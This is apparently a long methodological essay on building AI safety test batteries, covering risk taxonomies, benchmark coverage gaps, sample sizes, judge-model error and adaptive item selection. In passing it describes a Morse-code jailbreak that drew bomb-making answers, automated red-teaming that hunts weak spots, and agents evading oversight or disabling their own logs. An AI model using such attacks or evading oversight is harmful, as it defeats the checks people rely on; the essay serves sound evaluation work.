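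There are too many combinations of conditions to test each one well. Four risks, three kinds of test, three languages, tools or no tools, and one turn or several make 144 combinations, so 175 items would provide little more than one for each. The battery can instead include a minimum number of items for each condition on its own, but it then can't give a reliable result for a narrow combination such as multi-turn cyber requests in Arabic.

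Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a similar grid. They classify every prompt by subject, type of task and cognitive complexity, and fill the grid from three sources. Questions from real people preserve messy wording and unclear intentions, but rarely cover the most dangerous situations. Experts write prompts for those situations, and synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps. About 65% of the prompts stay the same between rounds. The main results concern news reporting and how well automated judges agree with experts, so they support the scoring method more than the grid.

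Propensity items need to be especially varied, because a tendency may depend on how the evaluator presents the choice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. For Claude Opus 5, that amount changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, it did not change. An evaluator could not have known beforehand that a single layout would be enough for those three models but misleading for Opus 5.

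Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that even a consistent result on such gambles may not carry over to real work. That is a good reason to use realistic agent tasks for the 35 propensity items on loss of control, although these tasks take more effort to write and run than questions about tokens.

### How finely to divide the risks

Published lists of risks vary widely in length. The Code has four fixed risks. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 hazards, grouped as physical, nonphysical, and contextual (where the danger depends on the situation). China's standard lists 31 risks. AIR-Bench divides risks more finely still and tests models for safety gaps that matter under different countries' rules.

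If a 250-item form is divided evenly, each category gets about 62 items when there are four categories, 21 when there are 12, and eight when there are 31. Broad categories give steadier results but can hide gaps, since all 62 items on weapons could be about chemistry and none about pathogens. Narrow categories prevent that, but eight items are far too few to measure a category well.

The designer can use both lists by nesting the narrow categories inside the broad risks. The blueprint sets how many items each broad risk gets, and the designer must spread those items over its narrow categories, but the evaluator reports results only for the broad risk. If the system stays the same, a year of quarterly forms would supply 32 items for each of the 31 narrow categories, which might be enough to spot a serious weakness.

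The lists also differ in what they count as a risk, so a designer can't convert one into the other just by splitting or merging categories. *AILuminate* covers the text a chatbot produces in response to dangerous or undesirable prompts, so it can supply items that test safeguards. The Code's loss-of-control risk concerns what a model does with its abilities, which *AILuminate* mostly doesn't cover.

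### What popular benchmarks leave out

Reusing items from existing benchmarks would save a lot of work. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how far this would help a company meet the European Code. They used public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to identify the benchmarks these companies used, then excluded those that only measure coding or mathematics. They selected five popular benchmarks and one newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, with 194,955 questions across the six.

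Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The team used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, fewer than the 14 and ten in the final Code. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels were closest to the experts'. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all the questions.

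On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested reliability. These categories overlap because a question can have several labels. Only 31 questions in the whole collection tested cyberattack skills, and five tested autonomy. None tested for evasion of human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion between AI systems.

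Prandi and colleagues also matched these labels to the Code's four fixed risks. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so they relied on expert judgement.

| Risk | Reported coverage | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on these weapons |
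| Cyberattacks | 0.8% | 31 on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% for manipulation is much too high because it includes questions about hallucination and bias, and counts a question more than once if it has several of the relevant labels. The 642 questions about manipulation itself make up only 0.3% of the collection. Even the 0.4% for loss of control consists almost entirely of questions labelled as testing misalignment. Most of those are exam questions about ethical theories, which don't test whether a model would switch off its own log.

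A large number of questions can therefore cover very few risks. The MMLU benchmark supplies 115,700 of the questions, taken from academic and professional exams. The study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so nearly all of the apparent safety testing on MMLU actually tests knowledge. Adding more exam questions would increase the total without measuring the risk of cyberattacks.

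The sample of 597 was too small to show whether Gemini could recognise rare kinds of question. Going by Gemini's count, a sample of that size would usually contain no questions about weapons of mass destruction, so the good overall agreement is little evidence for the figure of 17. The true number could easily be several times higher, though still a tiny share.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used biology tests from SecureBio, but those tests are not among the six benchmarks. The study also leaves out confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. The study is therefore strong evidence that a company can't build its battery from the most popular public benchmarks, but weak evidence about what the companies test in private. The designer in the example blueprint would have to write nearly all the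 loss-of-control items or get them from specialists.

### Eight benchmarks that measure about three things

Specialised safety benchmarks can also duplicate one another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 AI models on eight such benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total. They dropped items that no AI model answered or on which all of them scored the same, leaving 5,067. They then fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight estimated levels.

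The researchers applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. This method looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Three factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' levels, and two explained 69%. The researchers regard only the finding of at least two factors as robust, because the usual criteria give conflicting results on whether there is a third.

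| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues classify five of the eight benchmarks as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet those five fall under three factors. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, have a correlation of 0.89, so including both in a battery adds little information. The factors for refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. A benchmark's name and stated purpose are therefore poor indicators of what it would add to a battery.

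The grouping of the benchmarks into three factors may also partly reflect how they score responses. The four benchmarks under refusal strictness all use a language model as the judge. The two under contextual harm both look for particular strings of text, and the two under truthfulness use other kinds of automated scorer. To test this explanation, someone would need to score the same responses by several methods and check whether the benchmarks still form the same groups.

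None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or would evade oversight. Three factors are a fair summary of this collection, but not a complete list of what a safety battery should measure. The study also used its item estimates to build much shorter tests and to detect models that deliberately underperform, but those tests have the same gaps.

### Why an average safety score misleads

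OR-Bench-Hard is the set of harmless requests on which stricter models tend to do worse. If an evaluator averages it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a model can raise its score by refusing more of everything. Here are two imaginary models:

| Model | Harmful set A refused | Harmful set B refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of all three | Average with A and B as one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
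| X | 80% | 80% | 90% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Y | 95% | 95% | 62% | 84.0% | 78.5% |

Model Y scores higher than model X on the average of all three tests, although it refuses 38% of harmless requests and X refuses only 10%. Two of the tests are similar and both reward strict refusal, so the average counts it twice. When the evaluator merges those two tests, X scores comfortably higher. Neither ranking is simply right, since a developer might accept many needless refusals to get stronger protection. But that decision shouldn't depend on how many benchmarks happen to be in each group.

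Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the score for harmless requests raises the average correlation between the three refusal tests from −0.18 to 0.78. The tests then form a coherent scale of strictness, but it should not be called a scale of safety, because a model that refuses every request would get the highest score.

An average across risk areas can also hide a failure in one of them, as China's combined pass mark can. A profile, with a separate result for each kind of test in each risk area, is safer. For the revised example, the profile would have 11 results, nine for the four risks above and two for vulnerable users. If the decision depends on the worst result, the evaluator has to allow for false alarms. If each result has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, every round has a 43% chance of at least one. Checking an alarm takes little extra work,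 because the evaluator only has to retest that risk area with new items.

### Risks that nobody listed

A critic might object that a fixed battery only finds problems someone has already thought of. Each item comes from a scenario on a list, so a system could do well on all 250 items and still fail in a way the list doesn't include.

The usual remedy is to set aside some effort for exploration. In the example, testers would search freely for new failures between rounds, and the evaluator would choose from these and recent incidents to fill the 25 places it had held in reserve. A new failure would stay in this reserve for a round or two before moving into the regular blueprint.

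Some of the search can be automatic. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write attacks and another to judge the responses of the system under test. The program first covers every category on its list of risks. It then directs more of its attacks at the categories with the worst results, varying the language, format and setting to avoid repeating the same attack. In every system with a baseline for comparison, this method found a higher rate of failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts. The evidence it found depended on which models were paired as attacker and judge.

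This kind of search would be good for finding attacks like the Morse code one, where the risk was familiar and only the format was new. But Zhang and colleagues still give the program a list of risk categories to search. The evaluator can change the list, but someone has to think of a missing category before it can be added. Human testers have more freedom, though they also tend to look where earlier problems appeared.

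Results from the reserve should be reported separately. A program that concentrates on weak spots will find a high failure rate by design, so the rate doesn't estimate how often users would see such failures. Items based on known incidents don't represent general performance either. If the system passes one after the developer fixes the problem, the pass shows that the repair worked, but adding it to the main score would make the system look better in general.

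No one knows how large the reserve for newly discovered risks should be. If each discovery needs a dozen items, 25 places are enough for only two discoveries a quarter. A larger reserve would take items away from known risks and make those results less precise. The number of discoveries is also a poor guide to the right size, because finding few in a quarter could mean that the system is safer or that the testers searched in the wrong places.

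Items derived from incidents also depend on someone noticing the incident. A hospital knows when it can't open its records, but a voter may never suspect that a chatbot has slowly persuaded them of something false. An agent that switches off its own log removes the evidence that would have led to a new item.

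## How many test items are needed

A points system can divide 250 items among the risks, but it can't show whether 250 is enough. In the original example, the AI system passed 60% of the cyberattack capability items in January and 72% in April. Each form had 25 of these items, so the AI system went from 15 passes to 18, and the three extra passes might be luck. The same rise in pass rate on a longer form would be less likely to be luck, but the right length depends on what the evaluator plans to do with the result.

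### Starting from the decision

In that example, the developer must add stronger filters if the system passes more than 10 of the 25 items. A system's true pass rate is the rate it would reach on an endless supply of similar items. A system with a true rate of 50% is clearly over the threshold, but by chance it would pass 10 or fewer items on 21% of forms, and the developer would not have to add the filters. A system with a true rate of 30% would pass more than 10 items on 10% of forms, and its developer would add filters unnecessarily.

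With 100 items and a cut score of more than 40 passes, those two error rates fall to 3% and 1%. An evaluator limited to 25 items could instead lower the cut score to more than 7 passes. The 50% system would then fail to trigger the filters only 2% of the time, but the 30% system would trigger them 49% of the time. That might be acceptable if the filters are cheap.

Before choosing the number of items, the designer has to decide how far past the cut score a system can be before a miss becomes unacceptable, and how often a miss may happen.

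### The margin of error of a pass rate

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between the score on one random form and the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula:

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error (SE) of a pass rate p on n items is sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n). About 95% of randomly drawn sets of n items give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so evaluators usually report 1.96 × SE as the margin of error. For a 90% pass rate on 1,000 items, the standard error is sqrt(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.0095, and the margin is 1.9 percentage points.

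| Items | Margin at 50% passes | Margin at 90% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 points | 11.8 points |
| 32 | 17.3 points | 10.4 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 250 | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The number of items needed for a margin of m is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m², where p is the pass rate. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many items. At a pass rate of 90%, a margin of five points takes 139 items and a margin of two points takes 865.

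The Chinese standard that National Technical Committee 260 administers sets a pass mark of 90% on a sample of 1,000 items, which is enough for a fairly precise overall result. A service with a true rate of 88% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one at exactly 90% would pass about half the time. A company that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true rate of about 91.5%.

The same draw gives a much less precise estimate for any single risk. If the 1,000 items are divided equally among the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32, and the margin of error at 90% grows to about 10 points. A five-point margin for every risk would require 4,309 items, more than twice the smallest bank the standard allows.

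The size of the bank also affects the margin for the score on that bank. A draw of 1,000 items from a bank of 2,000 covers half of it, so the margin for the whole bank is only 1.3 points. The margin for the wider population of similar questions is still 1.9 points, which matters because users don't take their questions from the bank.

When a system passes 90% of 32 items, the ordinary formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.6% to 100.4%, although a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If the system passes all 32, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is certain. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

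For small samples they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses z = 1.96 and runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%. It runs from 76% to 97% for 29 passes out of 32, and from 89% to 100% for 32 out of 32.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Safeguard tests often concern failures that should almost never happen. If a system fails each item with probability p, the chance that it gets through n items without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of clean results an evaluator needs before ruling out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence:

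n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Passing all n items rules out a failure rate above roughly 3/n. The revised blueprint has 21 safeguard items on cyber misuse, so a perfect score on them is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 13%.

Requiring zero failures can also fail a system that is safe enough. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 items without a failure only 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to allow one failure and still support a rate below 1% needs 473 items, and has to choose that plan before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to keep adding items after each failure until the result looks acceptable.

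*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would have about 1,000 daily failures. The calculation assumes that the test items resemble the requests people send, and Broadwater notes that it doesn't model adversarial use.

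Adversarial items break that assumption, so the measured failure rate can be too high or too low. A 2% failure rate on items chosen to cause failures probably overstates the rate among ordinary users. But a determined attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. An attacker may also find a method that is missing from the bank. The system that answered bomb-making questions in Morse code could have passed 2,995 items in plain English, and the evaluator would have wrongly ruled out a failure rate that was close to 100% for anyone who knew the trick.

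To estimate how often a system fails in everyday use, a designer needs a separate sample of ordinary requests. The adversarial items can still show whether the safeguards have become stronger or weaker against known attacks.

### Telling two versions apart

Comparing two scores takes more items than measuring one, because both contain random error. When the two forms share no items, the standard error of the difference is

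sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For 15 and 18 passes out of 25, the standard error of the difference is 0.133, which gives a 95% margin of error of 26 percentage points around a rise of 12. The result is consistent with a large improvement, no change or a moderate decline.

To plan a comparison, the evaluator also has to choose its statistical power. With 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of items on each form is

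n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Distinguishing 60% from 72% takes about 240 items on each form. Distinguishing 95% from 93% takes about 2,200, because the gap is six times smaller and the formula squares it. The lower random variation near 100% offsets only part of that.

Giving both versions the same items usually reduces the number. A hard item tends to be hard for both, so its difficulty largely cancels out and the comparison depends on the items where the two results differ. If d is the share of items with different results and g is the gap between the scores, the evaluator needs

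n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

If, after a filter update, the system fails 3% of the items it used to pass and passes 1% that it used to fail, then d is 4%, g is 2%, and about 780 items are enough. The saving depends on how closely the two versions' results match. If their passes and failures were unrelated, d would be about 11.3% and the formula would again give about 2,200. Testing both versions on the same items therefore helps most with small changes to one system, though every reuse also exposes the items.

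A small test can easily miss a real difference between two versions, so finding no difference on one is poor evidence that they are equally safe. This matters for the European exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Suppose both models have a true score of 50% on a dangerous capability, and the company wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new one scores at most two points higher. If each model is tested on different items, the company needs about 7,700 items per model.

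### Related items

All of these formulas assume that each item provides independent evidence. That isn't true of a dozen items that vary only the topic or wording of one red-team attack. A system that resists one will probably resist most of the others, so together they provide much less information than 12 separate attacks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary margin of error hardly changed, so intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time.

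Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items from each source. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if items from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives how many unrelated items they are worth. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics problems, so ten variants have a design effect of 7.66, and the 100 problems are worth about 13. At the same correlation, a dozen variants of one attack are worth 1.3 separate attacks. Writing more variants would barely help, because any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ separate attacks.

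The correlation depends heavily on the items. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. The mathematics figure comes from a single small model, so a designer should estimate ρ from their own earlier results. Qiu's work suggests this is practical. Results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

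If the evaluator has already run the test, clustered standard errors can correct the margin. Miller recommended them for AI evaluations in 2024, and Bowyer and colleagues give his formula. It takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items from the same source:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

Each y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, ȳ is the average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If 20 items fall into four groups of five, and every item passes in two groups and fails in the other two, the ordinary standard error is 0.11. Each group contains 20 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes 0.25, so the sum over the four groups is 20 and the extra term is 20/400, or 0.05. The clustered standard error is 0.25, the same as four independent items would give.

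The correction works badly with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still unreliable in small samples. In Qiu's extreme case, all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, and a related method that resamples whole repositories never produced an interval containing the true score. Results from one source can't show how much sources differ, so the designer has to spread items over many sources from the start.

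### Running the same item again

Repeated runs measure the randomness in a model's responses, but they are a weak substitute for new items. With n items and k runs of each, the standard error is

sqrt((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose a test has 50 items with an average pass rate of 60%, and that the variance in pass rates between items and the average variance between runs of the same item are both 0.12. Running each item once gives a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points, and running each item ten times gives 10.1. More runs of the same items cannot bring the margin below 9.6 points. Running 500 different items once each, which takes the same 500 runs as running 50 items ten times, would give a margin of 4.3 points.

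Repeats are more useful when the question is about a particular item, such as how often a known attack works. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk, first with three runs per prompt and then with up to 100. Some prompts that had looked safe after three runs produced failures later, and estimates of failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 runs. In all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test.

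Some of that drop is arithmetic. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three runs, but only a 37% chance in a hundred. The drop doesn't mean that the shorter test underestimated the average failure rate. Broadwater's results for each kind of risk also rest on just five prompts, however many times each was run, and the models were older or small. Most items should be run once or a few times, with long series of repeats saved for attacks whose success rate matters in itself.

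The definition of a failure can matter more than either number, and more runs can't settle which definition is right. Broadwater estimated from 9,000 responses per model that when only harmful responses counted as failures, Google's Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 1.3%. Including other non-refusals raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% but left Gemma's unchanged.

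### Unreliable judges

Many batteries use another language model to decide whether a response passes, which adds error that a longer test may not reduce. Rerunning a strict judge does not correct for its strictness either. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judge models on the same responses. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between ten runs of one judge. On a measure of faithfulness, one judge gave an average of 0.898 and another 0.823.

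*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same pattern for safety judgements in several languages. It also warns that high agreement can be misleading when most responses belong to one class. For example, two judges who each label a random 94% of responses safe will agree 89% of the time.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried to measure how much each source of error contributes. He used 141 items from *AILuminate*, three judges, five wordings of the judging instructions and three settings for randomness, and repeated every combination eight times. This gave 50,760 judgements for about $12. Disagreement over which particular responses were safe accounted for 43.9% of the variance. The wording and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%.

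A smaller follow-up found a share of 60.6% with three leading commercial models as judges. MLCommons, where Messing also works, cites these results as a range of 44% to 61% "depending on judge tier". The range should be wider, because the follow-up also found 28.3% for three open-weight judges and 23.8% for the original mixture. The follow-up suggests that more capable judges won't necessarily agree more.

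These percentages describe variation between individual judgements, not the error in the final score. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of disagreements over particular responses, but not the effect of a judge's general strictness. Messing projected that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the safety score by 17.8%, whereas the basic formula predicts 50%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgements.

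More items can make the reported uncertainty more misleading. Messing simulated evaluations with illustrative amounts of error from the judge, wording and randomness, then calculated 95% intervals from the variation between items alone. The intervals contained the correct value 42% of the time with 20 items but only 7% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

Adding automated judges doesn't remove errors they all share. Messing compared different judging setups with the majority view of nine people on 50 political responses. A single judge with one wording and one randomness setting agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and settings raised this only to 80%. An evaluator therefore needs people to check some responses, and MLCommons plans to have people review the cases that are difficult for its automated judges.

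Human checks are especially important for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 3,000 items will produce about three real failures and 30 false ones. Having people review every flagged response removes the false failures but doesn't find the real ones the judge missed. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 373 clean items instead of 299. The evaluator can estimate the share of missed failures only by having people review some responses that the judge passed.

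### Long tasks for agents

Tests of AI agents can be so expensive that evaluators cannot afford even 25 items. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported results of 3 completions in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. For samples this small, an evaluator can use the exact interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider somewhat too wide, or the Wilson interval.

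| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% |

If two versions of a system scored 3 and 6 out of ten on the same task, the gap would be weak evidence that one is more capable. If they were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. With true rates of 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 40 attempts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten attempts at one task are repeats of a single item, so the interval applies to that task and not to cyberattacks or autonomous work in general.

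Ten attempts may still be enough for a decision that depends only on whether the system can do the task at all. One genuine completion shows that it can, and the evaluator can stop there. If all ten attempts fail, the formula for rare failures, applied to completions instead, rules out only success rates above about 26%. An attacker who can make 50 attempts might succeed at least once even at a much lower rate.

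Partial credit can provide more information from each expensive attempt. If a simulated attack has 20 steps, the evaluator can record how many the agent completes, so an agent that stops at step 18 scores higher than one that stops at step 2. However, the steps can't count as 20 separate items, because an agent that fails at step 3 may never reach step 4.

The shortage of long tasks is harder to get around. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has a suite of 228 tasks, but only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. An agent that completed all five could still have a true success rate of 48% on tasks of that length. Running each one 20 times would show how reliably the agent completes those five, but would reveal very little about how it would do on a sixth.

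## Shortening the battery by choosing informative items

Long agent tasks are scarce, but question-and-answer tests often have thousands of items, most of which reveal little about any particular system. A system that can write working exploits will correctly answer every beginner's question on computer security, so asking those questions costs money and adds no information. An evaluator who knows how hard each item is, and how well it separates stronger systems from weaker ones, can leave out the uninformative items.

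### How much an item reveals

In the two-parameter model, an item's information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance that the system passes. P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when a pass and a failure are equally likely, and approaches zero as the result becomes certain. Because the formula squares a, doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information if P stays the same. The two items compared earlier both have a difficulty of 1:

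| System's level θ | Information with a = 1.5 | Information with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

One sharp item gives as much information as nine blunt ones at θ = 1, but less than a single blunt one at θ = 4, because the system is then almost certain to pass the sharp item.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 at θ = 1 takes 20 of the sharp items or 178 of the blunt ones. But the same 20 sharp items would give a system at θ = 4 a standard error of 1.4, which is almost useless, so a short test works only for systems near the level its items suit.

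### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed short test, which gives every system the same few items, can work badly if it is built by simply keeping the items with the most total information across past models. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this method on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts. They measured how well 51 items reproduced the full set's ranking of models, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. The simple method reached 0.68. A method that added items one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the models' combined standard errors, reached 0.87. The likely reason is that the items with the most total information can all be informative about the same models.

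An adaptive test chooses the items separately for each system. The software starts with an estimate of θ, gives the system the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate, and repeats. In this example every item has a = 1.5, and the software begins by assuming that the system is typical of past ones (θ = 0, with a standard deviation of 1):

| Item | Estimate before | Difficulty chosen | Result | Estimate after | Standard error |
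|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | Fail | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The test can stop after a set number of items or, as in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), when the uncertainty falls below a preset threshold. Reaching a threshold of 0.3 would take about 20 items here.

Adaptive testing is most useful when systems differ widely in ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a model whose ability rose steadily during training. The most informative items at the end were very different from those at the start, so no single short test would have suited the model throughout.

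### How well short tests reproduce long ones

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors they had found in eight safety benchmarks. They chose the items using 75% of the models, tested them on the other 25%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of the same size with the same number of items from each benchmark.

| Factor | Typical error, chosen items | Typical error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
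|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together use 75 items, less than 2% of the collection. But most of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise score, which would also shorten a test made of random items. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, the 25 chosen items in each test gave the same precision as about 44 random ones for refusal strictness, 34 for truthfulness and only 27 for contextual harm.

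About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and cost 97% to 99% less than running each benchmark in full. At 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. By 50 items, random sampling was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing kept its advantage longer on a combined score for all eight, where random sampling needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

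This pattern matches the findings of earlier projects such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench, which cut capability tests to between 1% and 3% of their items. It also fits the results of Spagliardi and colleagues on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results, against 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, the correlation was 0.94 for adaptive items and 0.93 for random ones. The researchers explain that AIR-Bench has few items that separate models sharply, so an adaptive test soon uses them up, while a larger random draw includes some by chance.

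Choosing items can also work worse than sampling them at random. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, random sampling reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with 3,000. This may be because the researchers had only 19 models from which to estimate values for so many items, although 19 were enough for WMDP-Bio. On HarmBench they found no advantage over random sampling, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. The two studies used different models, and one mainly judged the ranking while the other mainly judged the score. A designer should therefore compare any short test with a random one of the same length before relying on it.

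The quoted savings also leave out the responses needed to estimate the item values. Running a bank of 5,000 items on 100 systems takes 500,000 responses, the same number as 2,000 sittings of a 250-item form. It may also reveal secret items to every company that hosts one of those systems. Estimating the values is worthwhile if the evaluator will reuse the items many times, but not for a single evaluation.

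### What a short test can miss

A short test that reproduces a long test's score also has that test's faults. Ten well-chosen items from the textbook-biology test would still measure textbook knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the full benchmarks predict safety in use. They also found that how the score is defined could matter more than which items are chosen. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, which reward answering harmless requests, before averaging the eight benchmarks, 25 random items recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65. None of the item-selection methods they tried produced as large a gain.

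Choosing items only for their information can also produce a test that doesn't match the blueprint. If the most informative cyberattack items all concern websites, an adaptive test may never include one about industrial control systems. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes a remedy called the shadow test. Before each question, the software assembles a complete test that includes the items already asked and satisfies the blueprint, then gives the most informative unused item from it. This keeps the coverage but gives up some information.

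Another weakness is that the item values come from past models. To test their stability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items' discrimination in the other. Even with a statistical correction for extreme estimates, discrimination in the second half was only 68% of its value in the first on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Since information depends on the square of discrimination (a²), the items would provide roughly 46% and 58% of the expected information, and the true standard error on AdvBench would be nearly one and a half times the calculated one.

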